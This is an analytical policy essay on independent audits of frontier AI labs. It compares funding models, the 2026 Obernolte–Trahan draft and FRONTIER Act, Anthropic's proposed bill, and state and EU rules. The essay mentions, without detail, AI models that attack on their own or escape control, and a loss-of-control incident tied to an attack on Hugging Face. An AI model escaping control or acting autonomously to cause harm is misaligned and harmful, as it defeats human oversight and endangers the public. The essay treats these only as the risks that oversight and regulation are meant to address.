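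Insurers have a similar interest in accuracy. The AI Underwriting Company runs technical tests of AI agents every quarter and issues certificates, while the audit firm Schellman (2026) collects and reports the other evidence. If the company also insures an agent it certifies, it loses money if the agent turns out to be bad. But it earns money from certification, so its incentive to be strict depends on how much of the insured risk it keeps. The certificates cover only products built on models, not the models themselves.

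An insurer could also choose the auditor while the client pays. POGO, a group that investigates waste and misconduct in the US government, lists this in *Accounting's Big Lie* among the possible reforms of financial auditing, along with letting a regulator or a stock exchange choose. POGO also suggests paying a separate team a bounty for each problem it finds. Bounties would suit AI fairly well, because it is often easier to prove that a safeguard fails than that it works. The clearinghouse could decide which findings deserve payment.

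Finally, the industry could pay collectively. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a pooled fund under an independent nonprofit, which would also reduce the antitrust risk of competitors pooling money. The nonprofit Meridian Institute initially ran an earlier industry fund, the AI Safety Fund, this way. A columnist in Accounting Today also prefers pooled money, arguing that who funds an examiner affects what the examiner is willing to find.

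In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded body that supervises American brokers, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares the expected industry funding with the way issuers pay for their own credit ratings. FINRA tries to limit this conflict of interest by giving public members a majority on its board, but they can have conflicts too. The article adds that FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset, as an examination of a frontier lab might.

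A compulsory levy would fix the main weakness of the opt-in fee, which is that a lab can save money or escape an audit by leaving. Congress could require every frontier lab to pay in proportion to its revenue or computing power, as it requires listed companies to pay for the PCAOB. The levy could fund the audits as well as supervision. It would also give the clearinghouse a steady income, so it could keep auditors on its list between assignments and pay for re-checks that no lab had requested.

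## Bills that would license or require outside auditors

The main audit bills in Congress would require the largest labs to have outside audits, but would not create a levy of this kind. Each lab would hire its own auditor from organisations the government has licensed, which the bills call independent verification organisations (IVOs).

### Regulatory markets and SB 813

The idea predates the bills. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments decide what results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that let standards slip.

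This should work well where the government can count failures, as it can with car accidents. AI catastrophes are too rare to count, so a government would mostly have to judge a private regulator by its methods.

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 with Fathom's support, applied the idea to AI. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify models, and developers could have used the certificate as a defence in injury lawsuits. The bill stalled in the state Senate. The federal proposals also use licensed private bodies, but they don't give developers that defence.

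### How the June draft would license auditors

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Its audit rules would apply to any company that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

CAISI would issue the licences. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, how it would check that a lab had fixed a problem, and how it would keep its methods up to date. CAISI's director could approve the plan only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. The director would have to revoke the licence if the auditor lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or fell behind the technology, or if a model it had verified turned out not to be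 safe enough.

Under the draft, a model is safe enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is roughly a material risk that the model will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by helping to make a weapon, attacking on its own or escaping control.

This standard is hard to apply. Suppose a model brings $60 billion of benefits a year, and a disaster would cost $5 trillion. The model passes if the auditor puts the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 200, for an expected loss of $25 billion, but fails if the auditor puts it at 1 in 50, for an expected loss of $100 billion. No existing test can reliably tell these two probabilities apart. The standard also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, and the people who bear the danger may not be the ones who benefit.

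The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, though Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, calls this an order of magnitude more than CAISI's current $15 million. The new amount is between six and seven times that figure, but ten times CAISI's regular budget if its loan is excluded. CAISI could also charge auditors and large labs fees to recover its costs, and pay technical experts up to the vice president's salary.

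### What a lab would do with the findings

A lab would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of the law's passage and be audited every six months after that. The auditor could ask for unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems. The lab could impose narrow limits to protect trade secrets, and the auditor would describe any significant limit in its report. METR has no legal right to request this kind of access at Anthropic or OpenAI.

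The auditor would send its report to CAISI. Within 30 days of the audit, the lab would tell CAISI what the auditor had recommended and what the lab had done or planned to do in response. The auditor would add a signed opinion on whether those steps were enough. If the auditor later learned something that invalidated an earlier finding, it would have seven days to tell CAISI.

However, the lab would not have to follow the recommendations, as Transformer has pointed out. It could report that it had done nothing, and the auditor could reply that this was inadequate. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, claims that if an auditor found a product too dangerous to release, an attorney general could ask a court to block it. This is less certain under the draft, because a court could order a lab to comply with the audit rules, but those rules mainly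 require the lab to hire an auditor, cooperate and file reports. An attorney general might have a stronger case by showing that the lab had broken its own published safety framework, which the draft would require it to follow.

Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, or $365 million a year. That is most of a lab's annual revenue if it is just above the $500 million threshold, but less than 1% if it is $50 billion.

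The draft's audit rules would also expire three years after the law passed. The first audit would not be due until the end of the first year, so a lab might undergo only four or five audits. The public would see very little of them, because the reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests. CAISI would publish summaries that combined findings from several audits.

### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

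According to Transformer, the draft had almost no chance of passing in this Congress because its override of state law was too broad for most Democrats. Some Republicans also objected. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Representative Chip Roy of Texas calling any such override a "non-starter".

Obernolte and Trahan replaced the June draft's audit provisions with a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in July with two more Republicans and another Democrat. The bill, H.R. 9925, is still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

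The bill has two levels of audit. A lab that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, and had revenue above $50 million, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor would not need a licence, but neither it nor the lab could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. A lab that has spent at least $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the lab's safeguards are good enough. This judgement would cover models the lab uses only internally.

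The bill requires the government to set minimum standards for the frameworks, which would make it harder for a lab to protect itself with vague promises. Labs would have to publish both kinds of audit report, with redactions, and officials could challenge excessive redactions in the IVO's report. A company would at least have to publish a bad finding, which it could have ignored under the June draft without the public learning of it.

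The bill would have a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, rather than CAISI, license auditors. It does not include the $100 million a year, and its only fees would cover the cost of registering labs. This is a serious weakness, because someone has to pay the staff who check the auditors.

The bill also provides a penalty that the June draft lacked. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and after that issue a 90-day order, renewable on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so deliberately could bring up to ten years in prison.

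The commerce secretary would have to give reasons and say what would end the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe. If the bill had been law in June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, the department might have had to use this procedure, though it could still have claimed a different reason, such as foreign espionage. A finding that was bad but not urgent would not lead to an order, and the lab could publish it and carry on.

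By late November the bill's future was uncertain. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that House Republicans hoped to approve the summer's AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January, when any bill that has not passed will have to start again. The article's description of the bill, including the $100 million, matches the June draft better than the bill Obernolte introduced.

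Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but their 56 to 44 Senate majority is short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and President Trump can veto what they pass (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects interest from both parties in rules for frontier models but declines to predict the scope or timing of a law.

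Representative Ted Lieu has a separate bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. The bill might therefore not cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the attack, because it treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident.

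### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline

In October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Under the bill, outside evaluators would periodically examine labs and their models but would not need a licence. Mehr News' *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, drawing on Reuters, reports that labs could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would report an immediate danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their work.

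To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a judge that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. This definition of catastrophe is close to the FRONTIER Act's, so the main difference is who decides whether to stop a model.

A judge would offer some protection against the political motives that critics suspected in June. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lab could get a hearing from the commerce secretary, but it could not go to court until the first order became final, which might take six weeks, unless it objected on constitutional grounds. But a judge would probably take longer than an official to understand the technical evidence, and a dangerous model could do a lot of damage in the meantime. A compromise would be to let the secretary act alone for a week or two and then require a judge's approval.

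The lack of a licence is harder to defend. Without one, a lab could replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one that the government could not disqualify. Anthropic's version would also override some state laws. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the company conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

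A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which calls for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside labs. He would also let the government block risky training, and would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. UK AISI had only four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Such a wait would solve that problem, unless it applied only to internal research, in which case a lab could still release the model to customers on the first day.

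### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, does not require an audit. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risk. It must also state in its report on each new model how much outsiders were involved, and it could state that none were. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

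Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but both laws let them decide whether to hire an outside assessor.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a requirement. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. A company can skip the outside test only if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

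| Rule | Who gets audited | By whom | Against what | With what access | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | An IVO licensed by CAISI and hired by the lab | The lab's framework, and whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Unredacted records, staff and systems, with narrow limits | The lab must respond but need not fix the problem |
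| FRONTIER Act, lower level | Labs that spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years | A third party with no financial ties to the lab | The lab's framework, which must meet minimum standards | Records, staff and systems | A published report; fines for breaking the framework |
| FRONTIER Act, upper level | Labs that spent at least $10 billion in three years | A licensed IVO hired by the lab | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Unredacted records, staff and systems | A published report; an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |
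| California's SB 53 | Nobody has to be | Anyone the lab chooses | No set standard | Whatever the lab allows | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the disclosure rules or the lab's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody has to be | Anyone the lab chooses | No set standard | Whatever the lab allows | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations of the act |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories' most capable models, with exceptions | A qualified independent evaluator | The severe risks the code covers | Enough for a proper test | The Commission can take a broken promise into account when it enforces the AI Act |

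### Whether an audit should protect a lab from lawsuits

Supporters of a legal defence like the one in SB 813 argue that companies need an incentive to join a voluntary scheme, and that a company that has done what an expert asked should know its legal position.

A lab has less reason to take precautions the auditor didn't think of if a certificate protects it from claims. Suppose a lab could spend $5 million to cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. If the lab would have to pay for the accident, the precaution is worth buying because it saves $10 million on average. If the certificate protects the lab, the precaution only costs it money. The lab usually knows more about its model than the auditor does, so the neglected precautions could be important.

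Neither federal bill gives labs this protection. The June draft would preserve existing rights to sue, including over defective products, and the FRONTIER Act would keep generally applicable state laws in place. A court might still treat a good audit as evidence that a lab had been careful. That seems reasonable, because the injured person could argue that the auditor missed something.

Under both bills, nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the auditor's wilful misconduct had led to death or serious injury. A company that lost $2 billion of property could not sue even for wilful misconduct. There is a strong case for some protection, because a nonprofit with a budget of a few million dollars could never insure itself against such claims and might refuse the work. But the bills give auditors more protection than this problem requires.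 They could instead cap an auditor's liability at the amount of insurance it can buy, which would leave some penalty for carelessness.

Without lawsuits, the main threat to a bad auditor is losing its licence, and the strength of that threat depends on how much income the licence brings. Under the June draft, the threat would weaken as the law neared its three-year expiry, because an auditor with six months left would have little income to lose. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. It would also let an auditor keep its licence after a failure if the auditor had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the lab ignored. Without that protection, auditors would be safest avoiding the most dangerous labs.

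### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase can mean that large companies support rules their smaller competitors can't afford to follow, or that companies come to control their regulators.

The first version of the charge is weak for these bills. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one sponsor, Scott Franklin, saying the bill covers only a "handful of companies". An ordinary start-up would not have to pay for an audit. The smallest lab covered by the audit rules would have spent an average of $333 million a year on AI, and a yearly AAL-2 audit, at about $1 million, would cost 0.3% of that. Staff time and paperwork could cost several times as much without threatening a company's survival.

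Labs could influence both the rules and the auditors. They employ many of the people who understand frontier models, and Anthropic has written a bill of its own. Auditors could also depend on very few clients. If the government licensed three independent verification organizations (IVOs) for six labs, each IVO would have two clients on average and get about half of its audit income from each, far above the usual threshold for concern. The bills call for independence from the AI industry but leave the definition of independence to later regulations, which the labs will try to influence.

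Labs now choose their evaluators without any licensing rules, so leaving labs unregulated would not remove their influence. A better response to Sacks's charge would be to assign auditors to labs, as in the clearinghouse proposal, but neither bill does so. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract part of its work to a specialist, which would help small groups such as SecureBio take part without meeting every condition for a licence. Under the Act, the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would also report every year on whether IVOs are independent and numerous enough.

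### Whether a small agency can supervise auditors

Trahan's office argues that private organisations can adapt faster than a federal regulator. Fathom similarly praises the FRONTIER Act for letting competing auditors improve their methods instead of writing one method into law. A body that licensed auditors would need fewer people than an agency that did all the testing itself.

A rough calculation supports this. If six labs each had two reports a year, and three officials spent six weeks on each of the 12 reports, the reviews would take 216 person-weeks, or about five full-time staff. Ten more might handle licences and repeat parts of the audits. The total of 15 is a fifth of the 75 people that a public evaluator might need to do the work itself.

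But those 15 people would need to be as skilled as the auditors, because before granting a licence they would have to decide whether the applicant's plan would keep a model's risk acceptable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open problem, with little agreement even about the main risks. The Washington Examiner opinion piece gives this uncertainty as a reason to license private auditors, because the science has to develop quickly. It is also a reason to doubt the licences, since an official can't easily certify a method when nobody knows how much testing is enough.

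Officials would probably keep their skills best by continuing to test models themselves. CAISI already does this, which makes it a better licensor than a new office with no laboratory. With the June draft's $100 million a year, it could afford both testing and licensing. Even at $400,000 per person, 90 people would cost $36 million. Easier hiring and distance from politics are therefore better arguments for private auditors than cost.

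Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary who licenses auditors would still be exposed to political pressure. The commerce secretary would appoint this official and could issue or withhold an emergency order against the official's advice. The bill does not protect the under secretary from dismissal.

### Whether state law should yield

Labs would prefer one set of rules to 50, and the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The argument for a single set of rules is stronger for audits than for most other requirements, because good auditors are scarce. If several states each demanded their own audit, the same few people would have to answer similar questions for each one.

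The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. They could still have regulated how people use AI, and state attorneys general could have received the audit reports and enforced the federal rules. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules only on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but the override would have no end date. According to a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the sponsors are targeting the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI praised the narrower override and the audit provisions but still wanted changes.

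California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack would probably survive either version, because it relies on general laws against misleading the public and creating a nuisance. But the FRONTIER Act's timing could leave a gap. The override would take effect immediately, but labs would have a year to publish a federal safety framework. Upper-level audits would begin a year after the government licensed the first IVO with room for a client. If the government never licensed one, these audits would never start, and states still could not require their own.

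Trahan has since moved towards preserving state laws, publishing an outline on 19 November that would keep any more protective than the federal one. Lieu is drafting a bill on the same principle. Broadband Breakfast reports that neither plan has become a bill yet. Treating federal law as a minimum would let states protect the public if Washington set weak rules or failed to enforce them, but labs might then face several different audits. Congress could avoid most of this duplication by letting states keep their own rules until licensed auditors were at work, and having states accept a federal audit after that.
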